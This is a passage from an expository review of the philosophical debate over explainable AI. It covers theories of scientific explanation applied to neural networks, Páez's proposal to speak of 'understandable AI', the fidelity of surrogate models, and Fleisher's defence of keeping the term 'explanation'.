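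Páez also denies that deterministic laws could link inputs to outputs. He writes that no class of inputs produces the correct decision every time, and that the same features are not guaranteed to lead to the same prediction. But a network can be deterministic without being correct, for example if it mistakes a particular cat for a horse every time. Retraining the network can change its predictions, and an explanation from LIME can change because LIME draws random samples, but neither affects what a network with fixed weights does with a given image. Páez seems to accept this a few pages later, when he rejects statistical explanations, arguing that a trained model "does not behave stochastically".

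Páez's objection from generality is better. Hempel required laws to be general, and he denied that joining a long list of particular facts into one sentence makes them a law. The value of each weight in a network is a particular fact, so Páez is right that Erasmus and colleagues should not count the weights among the laws.

The weights can instead be counted among the $C$s, along with the pixels. The $L$s would then state how any network of this type works: each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to derive an orbit likewise treats the masses and positions of the planets as $C$s. The arithmetic stays the same. It is still debatable whether a rule of computation is a law, because Hempel was thinking of laws of nature and this rule holds only because engineers build networks that way. If it isn't a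 law, the derivation isn't strictly nomological, but the rule is still true and the output still follows from it.

Páez also objects that the weights would not be intelligible even if everyone could see them, because the effect of one input depends on the others. In the tiny network, raising $x_2$ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.3 to the score if $x_1$ is 0.9, but adds nothing if $x_1$ is 0. In a large network, nobody could keep track of all such dependencies. Páez concludes that these interdependent influences do not lend themselves to an explanation.

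Erasmus and colleagues could accept everything here except the conclusion, since this is why they separate explanation from understanding. Hempel would have agreed with them. According to Mattioli and colleagues, he thought that words like "understanding" did not apply to the logic of scientific explanation, which he compared to mathematical proof. A network with unintelligible weights may therefore still pass Hempel's test.

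They do show that passing it is of little use to a radiologist. MYCIN's trace at least included the patient's symptoms and was short enough to read, whereas the derivation for the mammogram would consist of millions of multiplications. The two sides largely agree that a radiologist could do almost nothing with a complete list of weights, but they disagree about whether the derivation should still be called an explanation.

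### Statistical laws and single cases

Many laws only make an event probable. For these, Hempel proposed the *inductive-statistical* theory, which keeps the same schema but replaces the deduction with a probability $r$:

$$\begin{array}{ll} p(P \mid Q) = r & \\ Q \text{ holds in this case} & \\ \hline P \text{ holds in this case} & [r] \end{array}$$

The first line is the statistical law, and the number in brackets measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Hempel required this number to be close to 1.

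Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's theory of statistical explanation to explain a mammogram classifier's accuracy, rather than why it called a given image dense. In tests, the classifier agreed with experts in 87% of cases about whether tissue was dense, and they propose to explain such figures from facts about the mammograms and the training procedure. Páez objects that this changes what is being explained, because Hempel wanted to explain individual events. He also finds it unclear how details of the training could be statistical laws, and Erasmus and colleagues don't work out an example.

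The obvious way to return to individual events is to use the model's reliability as the law. A good cat detector very probably reports a cat when shown one, and this picture shows a cat, so the detector very probably reports a cat. Páez replies that this adds nothing to what people already knew, which is that the detector is reliable. The reply seems correct, because the loan applicant would learn nothing about her 0.38 from hearing that the bank's model is usually right.

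Still, people sometimes want to explain how accurate a model is. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) describes face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the difference to training data made up mostly of lighter-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced it significantly. The makeup of the training data explains a pattern in the systems' errors, but not any individual error. Erasmus and colleagues' proposal could therefore be useful, though seldom to someone who wants to know about her own case.

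The statistical theory causes a different problem for the indefeasibility thesis. In an invented example, a drug cures 95% of patients with an infection, and one patient takes it and recovers. The doctor then learns that the patient had a resistant strain, and that only 10% of patients with this strain recover after taking the drug. This fact lowers $r$ from 0.95 to 0.10, so the premises no longer explain the recovery by Hempel's standard. Hempel also required people to take all relevant knowledge into account, so the doctor can't ignore the strain.

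Erasmus and colleagues say that a statistical explanation with a low probability is less successful but still an explanation. Yet when they introduce the theory, they say that a gene mutation that made cancer less probable could not be used to explain a patient's cancer. They need to choose between these positions. Unlike a deduction, which remains a deduction however long it gets, a statistical argument can stop supporting its conclusion when it is lengthened. The thesis needs at least a restriction that separates added complexity from new evidence.

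### Causes and mechanisms

Hempel did not mention causes in either of his theories. In Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* theory of 1984, to explain an event is to show how causal processes and interactions led to it. A causal process can carry a mark. If someone scratches a rolling ball, the scratch travels with the ball, but a moving shadow cannot carry a mark. In a causal interaction, two processes meet and change each other, as when two balls collide.

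According to the *new mechanist* theories, which date from around 2000, explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism. The explanation lists the entities involved and their activities, and shows how these lead without gaps from a starting point to an end point. When biologists explain how cells make a protein, the entities include ribosomes and RNA molecules, the activities include binding and moving, and the mechanism ends when the ribosome releases the protein.

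For the mammogram classifier, Erasmus and colleagues count the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between units and layers as causal interactions. In the new mechanist version, the units and layers are the entities, signalling is their activity, the image is the starting point and the classification the end point. The explanation could extend down to the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need for this unless something in the circuits turns out to affect how the network classifies images.

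Páez replies that this talk of causes is an analogy. Each unit passes a number to the next, and a number can't carry a mark as a ball can. The computer chip does contain real causes, but he says they can't be matched to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that different physical elements carry out the computation each time the program runs.

Durán is probably right that the units of a network are not physical parts like ribosomes, but his claim that nobody can match the physical events to the mathematics is much less plausible. Engineers design chips so that physical states stand for numbers, and a programmer can stop a program and read the value stored at any point. His argument implies that no single physical account covers every run, but there could still be a true physical account of the run that gave the loan applicant 0.38. How well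 the causal theories apply therefore depends on what is being explained. The computer's calculation of her score last Tuesday was a physical event with causes, even though the bank's model is not a physical object, but hardly anyone would find a list of those causes worth reading.

Erasmus and colleagues mention that a description of what groups of units do might be easier to read. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) urge researchers to look for mechanisms in trained systems because existing methods fail to show how these systems work as a whole.

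### Interpretation as a second explanation

Erasmus and colleagues define *interpretation* as turning an explanation that somebody finds too hard (the *interpretandum*) into an easier one (the *interpretans*). They call a network interpretable if someone can do this for her explanation of it. People need interpretation if explanations of networks exist but nobody can follow them.

A *total* interpretation changes every part of the explanation. For example, a radiologist might replace an unexplained variable $v$ with "radiologically white tissue" wherever it occurs. In a *partial* interpretation, the explanandum stays the same and only the explanans or the reasoning changes, as when a mathematician finds a shorter proof.

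An interpretation is *local* if it explains only some of what the original explanation did. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, so its function is $h(x) = |x|$. Someone explaining only its outputs for positive numbers can use the simpler function $f(x) = x$, which gives the same outputs for those numbers. An interpretation is *approximate* if its simpler function only comes close to the original. LIME's interpretations are both local and approximate. Finally, an interpretation can restate the explanation in an equivalent but more familiar form, which Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation by *isomorphism*.

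This use of "interpretable" differs from Rudin's because a deep network can count as interpretable if a surrogate gives its users an easier explanation. Erasmus and colleagues admit that the benefit may be limited, since in practice a decision tree gets very large as it imitates a network more closely, and then it no longer makes the network easier to understand.

Approximation also conflicts with their claim that an explanation has to map accurately onto the world, because a surrogate that disagrees with the network on some inputs doesn't do so. Páez makes this point using Rudin's slogan that explanations must be wrong. If he is right, an approximate interpretation doesn't produce an explanation, although by their definition every interpretation does.

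One way to avoid this problem is to report only how often the surrogate agreed with the network. Such a report can be true, but Rudin would call it a summary of predictions, and it doesn't explain how the network reached them.

Páez finds a further gap. All four theories explain individual events, whereas a surrogate for a whole model is supposed to explain the model. The theories would therefore leave out global explanations, and philosophers have no agreed theory of how to explain something as general as a law. (Páez himself compares a model to a law of nature here, because it covers infinitely many inputs, which sits badly with his later claim that there is nothing general in a trained model.)

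### A fifth theory

According to Philip Kitcher's *unificationist* theory, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. For example, physicists can use Newton's laws to derive the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the rise of the tides by putting different masses and positions into the same equations.

*ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) agrees with Erasmus and colleagues about the other four theories but argues that neural networks are not explainable on Kitcher's unificationist theory. Kitcher judges a set of argument patterns by how many phenomena it covers, how few patterns it needs, and how strictly it limits what people can put into them. Prasetya grants that the mammogram classifier does well on strictness, because only numbers that represent pixels can go into the first layer. But it covers only images of breast tissue, and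 he counts the information about all its weights as premises, which makes a huge number of them. The number of premises is much of the reason networks fail Kitcher's criteria, so the indefeasibility thesis is false on his theory.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation that unifies less is still an explanation, though perhaps an unimpressive one. This makes Kitcher's theory much weaker. On the usual reading, a derivation counts as an explanation because it belongs to the set that unifies our beliefs best. Kitcher can therefore reject the claim that salt dissolved because it was hexed, since a pattern that mentions hexing covers fewer cases than one that leaves it out. If derivations from less unified sets also count, he can no longer reject the claim for that reason.

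Their other reply is more convincing. They say unification is a property of whole theories, so people should apply Kitcher's test to the theory of neural networks rather than to a description of one network. Researchers often reuse the same training methods and architectures. The mammogram classifier's 18-layer architecture, for instance, can also be used to classify photographs into about a thousand categories.

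Prasetya treats a network's weights as part of the argument pattern. If the weights are instead values that people put into the pattern, as they put masses into Newton's equations, the pattern is short and covers every network of that type. It would unify a great deal about how networks compute, but it still wouldn't tell a radiologist which features of an image the classifier had used.

Both sides accept Prasetya's suggestion that the question "are AI systems explainable?" is too ambiguous and that people should ask in what sense they are explainable. Lipton gave similar advice about "interpretable", but for "explainable", philosophy of science supplies several precise definitions to choose from.

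### Interventions and mathematics

Páez and his opponents also discuss James Woodward's *interventionist* theory, from 2003, which may suit networks better. Under this theory, to explain an outcome is to show how it would have changed if other things had been different. An intervention changes one factor and can affect the outcome only through that factor. On the loan form, someone could reduce the missed payments from two to one, leave the rest alone and see what happens to the score.

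Two accounts of explainable AI, by Watson and Floridi and by Buijsman, use this framework. Watson and Floridi describe a game in which players score proposed explanations. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise it, an explanation earns credit for describing the model accurately, for being simple enough for the person who needs it, and for citing factors that were responsible for the output. In his 2022 account, Buijsman stresses generalisation. He thinks a counterfactual helps only if it suggests a reasonable general rule. The applicant's letter would not meet this standard because it gives no general rule for how the bank treats debt.

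Erasmus and colleagues leave Woodward's theory out of their four theories because Woodward wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, and they think these qualities are irrelevant to whether something is explainable. Páez considers Woodward's theory a more natural choice than theories based on laws or mechanisms, but he criticises current counterfactual methods. Many vary one input and hold the others fixed, as if the inputs had no causal influence on each other. He argues that people can learn from these methods how to change an output, but not why it changes.

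This criticism is fair if the applicant wants advice. To pay off 2,000 of debt she might have to work longer hours, which would also change the income on her form. The criticism matters less if the question is about the bank's model, since the bank can run the model even on a form no one would fill in. Páez says many counterfactual statements can't be verified empirically and uses this to argue against requiring factivity, but a counterfactual about a trained network is unusually easy to verify.

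Buijsman later argued that explanations of this kind are not causal. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and people who want to explain a model usually want to know how that function behaves. A model is also software, and the same software can run on many machines. If a faulty chip made one machine print 0.83 instead of 0.38, people would say the machine had made a mistake, not that the model gives a different score. He agrees with Páez that Salmon's theory doesn't apply directly to such an abstract object.

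But Buijsman doesn't conclude that models have no explanations. An output can depend on an input without being its effect, just as the area of a square depends on the length of its sides. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that the rest can still apply to a model. If he is right, the lack of causes in a mathematical function is no reason to stop talking about explanation. Páez's conclusion that explanations in AI are "not even factual" would then be much too sweeping, since both a derivation from the weights and a checked counterfactual can be true.

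Without causes, though, it is hard to tell what explains what. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, even though anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate either from the other. The direction is clear because the pole causes the shadow, but mathematical dependence often runs both ways. For example, some programs start from the score an applicant wants and calculate the nearest form that would produce it, so it can be true both that a different form would have changed the score and that a different score would have required a different form.

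Buijsman solves this by looking at the order in which a computer carries out the steps. Every machine that runs the model starts with the form and ends with the score. Changing the form can change the score, but overwriting the score leaves the form as it was. The form therefore explains the score, rather than the reverse. This reintroduces causes in a secondary role, since it relies on what happens in real machines.

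The solution doesn't cover every explanation Buijsman accepts. Suppose a bank tries to make its model fair to two groups of applicants and finds that whenever it meets one common standard of fairness, it violates another. A theorem can explain this by showing that no model can satisfy three widely used standards at once, except in special cases such as groups with equal rates of default. This explanation doesn't depend on the order of steps in a program. Buijsman thinks mathematical explanations of this kind must get their direction from something else, and that there is probably no single source for all of them.

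## 2024: the proposal to replace "explainable" with "understandable"

In *Axe the X in XAI: A Plea for Understandable AI*, Páez argued that philosophical theories of explanation don't fit neural networks and concluded that the field should give up the word "explainable". He had been moving towards this position since at least 2019, when he argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers would have no clear goal until somebody worked out what it is for a person to understand a model or one of its decisions.

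### Understanding without an explanation

Part of Páez's 2019 argument was that explanations have to be true and that nobody can truthfully explain why a deep network made a particular decision. One reason he gave was that many such networks are stochastic, since developers use randomness in selecting data and training the network. By 2024 he had dropped this point and relied on the difficulty of verifying the weights.

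His other reasons would apply even if every explanation were true. Science students gradually learn to understand experts' explanations, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to learn that much computer science before using a model. What helps these users depends on what they already know and what they have to decide. Whether they trust a model depends on their circumstances too. Two loan officers with the same explanation and the same accuracy figures may reasonably disagree about relying on a model if one of them has more to lose from a bad loan.

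Páez also pointed out that people often come to understand something without anyone explaining it. A person who watches a mechanical model of the solar system can understand why planets sometimes seem, from Earth, to move backwards across the sky, even if they can't put the reason into words. A subway map distorts the distances and the positions of the tunnels, but passengers understand the network better from it than from an accurate plan. AI researchers tend to call aids like these "explanations". Páez thought this threatened to trivialise the word, because anything that helped anybody understand something would then count as an explanation.

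### The argument for a new name

His 2024 chapter adds the case for renaming the field. As premises and a conclusion, the argument of the two works is roughly this:

1. Scientific explanations have to be true, and nobody can give a true account of how an opaque network reached a particular output.
2. No other definition of "explanation" fits all the methods that researchers call explainable AI, and it would be arbitrary to stipulate one.
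3. What these methods do have in common is the aim of helping people understand AI systems, and people can understand a thing without having an explanation of it.
4. A field should not keep using a concept that can't do the job it wants done.
5. So the field should take its name from its aim.

Páez recommends either "understandable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", a label he takes from Watson and Floridi. The second is an odd choice for him, because Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that need no surrogate, and surrogates are Páez's preferred method. He also writes that once researchers attend to what people need, it becomes "largely irrelevant" whether anyone calls the results explanations. That is hard to reconcile with his call for a new name, unless he wants the name mainly to change what researchers aim for.

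The premise about truth is the weakest, since a counterfactual that the bank has checked is at least one true statement about why the applicant got 0.38. There is still an argument for "understandable" without that premise, because the methods may have little in common except their aim. But Gunning and Aha agreed with Páez about the aim and still named DARPA's programme after explanations, the means to it. It is normal to name a field either way, as with radiology, named after the rays it uses, and cardiology, named after the heart.

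The methods may not even share this aim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed one of the most influential counterfactual methods, hold that explanations should be "a means to help a data-subject act rather than merely understand", a view Páez quotes only in a footnote. His account of understanding makes the conflict smaller, because he counts successful action as a sign that someone has understood.

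### Success in use

Páez starts by distinguishing knowing from understanding. A person can learn that her coffee is cold by sipping it, but to understand why it is cold, she has to connect its temperature with how heat behaves. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, gives the example of a student who correctly answers that more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere causes global warming. If that is all she knows, she knows the cause but doesn't understand the warming.

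Philosophers often call what the student lacks "grasp", which is not much clearer. Páez instead describes understanding in terms of abilities, following Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. They hold that someone understands a thing if she can tell what would have happened had things been different, what would happen if certain things changed, and how to bring about a change she wants. A loan officer who understood the bank's network could say whether the applicant would have got the loan if she had been in her job longer, what would happen to her score if she took on another debt, and how someone could raise a score of 0.38 to 0.5. Páez adds other signs of understanding, such as being able to repair a system, improve it, profit from it or game it. An applicant who worked out how to get a loan by gaming the network would therefore understand something about it.

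Philosophers call this account *inferential*. Because Ylikoski judges understanding by performance, researchers can test the officer's understanding without guessing what is going on in her head. They can set her questions and mark the answers, as they do in forward and counterfactual simulation. The account does not supply a single standard for how well she must do, though. De Regt thinks the criteria for understanding change with time and discipline. In the seventeenth century, people generally thought a theory of motion was intelligible only if bodies acted by touching each other, but after Newton's success they accepted gravity acting at a distance.

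"Success in using the system" is also too loose a phrase on its own. In the experiments on apartment prices, someone who simply copied the model would have been using it successfully on ordinary apartments without understanding it at all. Páez is more precise in the abstract of the version posted in March 2024, which says the success lies "in drawing correct inferences" from the system. Someone who only copies the outputs doesn't draw any inferences from it.

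Kuorikoski and Ylikoski keep the requirement of truth, since someone who draws false inferences has presumably failed to understand. Páez drops it and follows De Regt, who asks only that a theory be intelligible and that the inferences from it fit the observations and one another. His best reason comes from the sciences. If an engineer uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed, her theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be strange to say that she can't understand the collapse. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for such theories and models, "true enough". A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, or because it is false only in irrelevant respects or in cases that nobody cares about.

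The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives a counterexample. A man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies that this works only in simple cases where someone can list all the relevant causes, and that machine learning is too complicated for that. But the network's complexity doesn't make every mistake about it harmless. If the bank tells an applicant that she was refused because of missed payments, when the real reason was her postcode, she misunderstands the refusal much as the man misunderstands the fire. The engineer's case is different because Newton's physics gives almost exactly the right answers about bridges, and she knows when it would stop doing so.

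### A list for stroke patients

Páez thinks surrogate models provide this sort of understanding, because they show a model's main features, how these interact and how they jointly affect the output. His main example is a list of rules for estimating the risk of stroke. Letham, Rudin and colleagues created it in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), using the records of 12,586 US patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Of these patients, 14% had a stroke within a year of diagnosis.

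The method first collects roughly 2,200 conditions that are common in the records, singly or in pairs, drawn from more than 4,000 drugs, diagnoses and other patient facts. It then searches for an ordered list of conditions that predicts strokes well, and is designed to favor short lists of short rules. A doctor reads the list from the top and stops at the first line that fits her patient.

| First line that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year |
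|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| Anyone else | 8.7% |

A doctor can easily answer "what if" questions with this list. It gives a 75-year-old patient whose only listed condition is a mini-stroke a risk of 23.8%. Without the mini-stroke, her risk would be 8.7%. If she had had the mini-stroke but were 65, her risk would still be 23.8%, because age matters on its own only when none of the conditions above it applies. A doctor who can answer such questions passes Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test for understanding the list.

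However, Letham and colleagues trained the list directly on the patients' records, so it isn't a surrogate that imitates another model, and a doctor who understands it hasn't understood a black box. Rudin, one of its authors, recommends models like this in place of surrogates. The list also supports her claim that the loss in accuracy can be small. If one patient had a stroke and another didn't, the list gives the first the higher risk about 75.6% of the time (counting ties as half). The figure is 77.4% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 72.1% for a simple score that doctors already used. Given these figures, a hospital could reasonably use the list instead of the forest.

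To build a real surrogate, the hospital would train the forest on the records and then fit a list to the forest's outputs. The percentages in that list would describe the forest's estimates, so the doctor would have to consider both how well the list matches the forest and how well the forest matches the patients. Letham and colleagues suggest something closer to a surrogate. They found that combining many possible lists predicts slightly better than any single one (77.5%), but nobody can follow the combination. They therefore suggest that a developer could show users a few of the single lists as example explanations.

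### Why not counterfactuals?

Páez prefers surrogates for the whole model to counterfactual explanations, though the latter might seem to be what people need if understanding is the ability to answer "what if" questions. He argued in 2019 that nobody can understand one decision without some understanding of the system that made it. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures, because that requires knowing something about the atmosphere. Similarly, the loan applicant's letter lets her answer one "what if" question, while a decision tree that imitates the network would let her answer many, since she could follow the branches that don't apply to her.

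He also objects that small changes to an input can produce a completely different counterfactual, and that there is no principled way to decide which changed application is closest to the real one. For example, it is unclear whether one fewer missed payment is a smaller change than 2,000 less in debt. These are fair points, but surrogates have similar problems. Letham and colleagues remark that decision trees are notorious for changing entirely after small changes to the training data, and an analyst who fits a surrogate also has to decide which applications it should match most closely.

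The experiments Páez cites don't settle the matter either. He says van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactuals didn't help people, while rules without counterfactuals helped them identify the decisive factor. But the rules in that experiment told people what would have changed the advice, and the explanations that didn't help were past cases, so the result, if anything, mildly favors counterfactuals. The experiment also tested explanations of single outputs, not a surrogate for a whole model. His better source is a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, which he says found that decision rules improved both understanding and trust more than counterfactual explanations did.

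There is a deeper difficulty. In 2019 Páez criticised methods that only relate inputs to outputs. He compared relying on them to trusting an oracle, and complained that they leave the black box untouched. But an analyst can fit a surrogate $M$ to a model $f$ using nothing except inputs and outputs, since all she is looking for is a simple model with

$$M(x) \approx f(x)$$

for most inputs $x$. This leaves the box just as closed as a counterfactual does. By 2024 Páez describes surrogates as tools that capture "functional similarities" with the original model, which is more accurate. Their advantage over a single counterfactual is that they cover more cases, and they don't necessarily reveal anything more about how the network works.

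### Agreement in 95% of cases

A surrogate that covers more cases can also be wrong about more of them. Suppose that the bank compares its network with the rule that refuses anyone who has missed more than one payment and owes more than a third of a year's income. On 10,000 past applications, the two agree 9,500 times. Suppose also that 400 of the applicants were in their first year of self-employment, and that the network refused all 400 because of this, while the rule would have refused only 100. (The numbers are invented.)

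| Applicants | Number | Rule and network agree | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of self-employment | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 9,400 | 97.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

A loan officer learns the rule, and the bank tests her by asking her to predict the network's decisions on 20 randomly chosen applications. If she applies the rule correctly, she can expect to get about 19 right. There is a 44% chance that none of the 20 applicants is newly self-employed, in which case the test can't reveal the problem. If all 20 were newly self-employed, she could expect to get only about five right, compared with ten by tossing a coin.

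The table counts the 100 newly self-employed people whom both the rule and the network refused as successes for the surrogate, but they are in a worse position than this suggests. One of them asks the officer why the bank refused him, and she tells him that he has missed several payments and owes too much. According to the rule, paying off his debts would be enough. He pays them off and applies again two months later, and the network refuses him again.

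Elgin's phrase "true enough" allows models to be false in cases that don't matter, so whether a model qualifies depends on who decides which cases matter. A bank might accept an account that is wrong about 4% of its applicants. An applicant among that 4% who has paid off his debts would disagree, and because the decision affects him, he has at least as good a claim as the bank to an account that is true enough for him.

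Páez has a good reply. By his own standard, the officer did not understand how the network treats newly self-employed applicants, since she told one of them how to change the outcome and was wrong. His account can therefore explain the failure, and the fault lies with a test that averages over everyone. In 2019 he also required surrogates to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations", and he conceded that surrogates can give people false assurance. The bank could compare the rule with the network separately for each group. If it then added a line to the rule refusing anyone in the first year of self-employment, agreement would rise to 9,800 out of 10,000, including all 400 in this group.

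The problem with this reply is that the bank has to think of self-employment before it can check it, and it won't think of everything. Also, saying that the rule is reliable for everyone except the newly self-employed is useful only if it is true. Páez no longer requires the surrogate to be true, but he still needs to require that statements about where it can be trusted are true.

### An editorial in an engineering journal

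In September 2024, a journal of the engineers' association IEEE published a five-page editorial with the same change of label in its title, *From explainable artificial intelligence (xAI) to understandable artificial intelligence (uAI)* (Abbass, Crockett and colleagues, 2024).

A simpler argument for the new label than Páez's is that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The mechanical model of the solar system provides understanding without an explanation. The apartment experiments could serve as an example of explanation without understanding, since participants who saw all eight weights still couldn't predict the model's output well. Páez would accept both halves of the claim, but Erasmus and colleagues would accept only that explanation isn't sufficient.

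Researchers may still have good reason to explain AI systems, even if explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Farmers are right to want rain, though they can irrigate instead and hail can ruin the harvest in a wet year. But researchers have to measure understanding separately, because an explanation may not produce it. They might also try other ways of producing it, such as letting people practise with a system and telling them when they have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

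Using the term "understandable AI" doesn't commit anyone to Páez's theory either. He argues that people show understanding through use and that understanding is compatible with some falsehood. Someone can prefer the new term because they think explanation and understanding can each exist without the other, without accepting either of his claims.

### Other meanings of "understandable AI"

The proposed name also has several meanings already. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, a review of 58 articles, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022) report that researchers use "explainable", "interpretable", "transparent", "understandable" and "responsible" AI interchangeably. They then give "understandable AI" a separate meaning, which concerns whether model developers and interface designers can together produce a human-centred design. Elsewhere, they list understandability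 as one of five effects explainable AI can have on users, along with trust, transparency, usability and fairness.

Trade writers often use the phrase to ask for plainer communication. Techopedia's *Explainable AI Isn’t Enough; We Need Understandable AI* recommends it to meet the needs of people without technical training. Two promotional posts, *Understandable Ai* and *UAI is Understandable AI*, use it for systems that are transparent by design, and contrast these with systems that need explanations after the fact. Under that definition, Páez's preferred case, an opaque network with a good surrogate, would not count as understandable AI.

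Ordinary English usage supports the posts. "Understandable AI" sounds like a description of the system itself, but adding a surrogate to a network doesn't change the network. "Explainable AI" has the same problem to a lesser degree, because people are used to the idea that someone can explain a complicated thing without making it simpler. The abbreviation "UAI" is no improvement, since it has long stood for Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an annual research conference.

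### Is understanding any clearer?

The most obvious objection is that "understanding" is as hard to define as "explanation". Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, call understanding "an elusive concept". Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can rest partly on falsehoods, and about whether understanding a decision is a different kind of understanding from understanding a system. Psychologists distinguish understanding what a thing is for from understanding how it works. For example, an alarm clock beeps because its owner wants to wake up at seven, and also because a circuit has closed, and a person can understand either of these without the other.

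Some philosophers would object that nobody can say what understandable AI is without first saying what an explanation is. Michael Strevens thinks that scientific understanding essentially involves explanation, and Kareem Khalifa has argued that a theory of scientific explanation can capture everything philosophically important about scientific understanding. Páez answers that they are discussing science, where true explanations exist, and that the link between understanding and explanation does not hold for opaque models. This answer depends on the weakest premise of his argument, that true explanations of such models are impossible.

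Páez considers it arbitrary to stipulate a definition of "explanation", but he selects one account of understanding from several rivals. A critic could just as well define an explanation as a true statement about a model that improves someone's inferences about it. The best defence of Páez's choice is that the account he selects comes with tests. People who disagree about what understanding is can still agree on whether the loan officer predicted 19 decisions out of 20.

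However, the tests do not require a new name. Speith and colleagues also define understanding by what people can do, and they still call the field explainable AI. Researchers can adopt the useful part of Páez's proposal under the existing name by stating which abilities a method should give to which people and then checking whether it does.

### Uptake

Several publications since then suggest that the old name has persisted, though a handful of examples can't show how widely it is used. Páez's chapter appeared in *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, edited by Durán and Pozzi (2026). The Swiss bookseller Ex Libris lists it in a part called "Scientific Explanation (XAI)", and lists another chapter titled "Can XAI Justify?". In the chapter after his, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh share his goal but keep the old name. According to Páez, they hold that explanations that aim at understanding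 are ethically preferable to ones that tell people how to get a different result.

Engineers have kept the name too. An April survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), has "Explainable AI" in its subtitle. The software company SAP's *Explainable AI (XAI)* treats understandability as part of explainable AI, listing it as one of several guiding principles and taking it to mean that users can grasp explanations without extra effort. IEEE, which published the editorial by Abbass and colleagues, also uses the old name in an undated introduction to the subject, *Explainable AI*. The introduction defines explainability as being able to say why a system produced a particular output, and interpretability as the stronger property of being able to inspect the model's mechanism directly. By that definition, Páez's other suggestion, "interpretable machine learning",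 would not cover a network that people can follow only through a surrogate.

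## 2021 to 2025: arguments for keeping the word "explanation"

Several philosophers accept much of the criticism of explainable AI but would keep the word "explanation". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, even shares Páez's view that researchers should start from understanding, and uses it to define the field's three main terms:

- A model is *interpretable* for a person if she can understand it well enough.
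- A model is *transparent* to her under exactly the same condition.
- A model is *explainable* to her if it comes with a method whose output puts her in a position to understand why the model made its decision.

Fleisher therefore treats the first two terms as synonyms. The bank's network could be explainable to the loan applicant without being interpretable or transparent, if it came with a good enough explanation. He doesn't say how much understanding is enough, but he stresses that understanding comes in degrees.

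On his account, someone understands why a thing happened if she grasps an explanation of it, and an explanation consists of information about *causal patterns*. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when somebody changes another. It can have exceptions, and it leaves out most of what affects the outcome. Suppose that for applicants with scores near 0.4, owing 1,000 less usually raises the score by about 0.03. The applicant grasps this pattern if she accepts it and can use it. For instance, she can work out that owing 4,000 less would probably raise her score from 0.38 to 0.5, and she realises that the pattern may not hold for her brother, who scored 0.9.

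Fleisher offers this as one way of understanding something and allows that there may be others, so he can accept Páez's example of the mechanical solar system. They disagree mainly about what an explanation has to be. Páez requires it to be entirely true. Fleisher follows the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who treats explaining as communicating information about causal patterns to a particular audience.

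### Gases, bats and LIME

Fleisher mainly argues against an objection by Babic and colleagues, who called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they saw them as rationalisations that leave people with a false impression of understanding. Fleisher restates the objection in three steps: a surrogate computes a different function from the black box, it sometimes gives different outputs, and a model with both faults probably can't provide much understanding. He accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because many good scientific models have both faults.

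One of them is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ as a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both errors, using numbers $a$ and $b$ that depend on the gas:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures within 0.5% of each other. In a one-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 11% higher than the van der Waals equation does. The ideal gas law's assumptions about molecules are false in both cases, but students who learn it still come to understand something about gases.

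Another of Fleisher's examples is further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed sometimes regurgitate blood for bats that haven't. Biologists have explained how this habit could evolve by modelling it as a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see how returning favours is beneficial in the long run.

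Fleisher argues that LIME distorts a network in similarly useful ways. Its linear equation is simple enough to follow. It gives unimportant features a value of zero, which signals that they make no relevant difference, just as the gas law does by ignoring the attraction between molecules. It also focuses on small changes to the input, the ones people can most easily make. In one well-known case, LIME helped people discover that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

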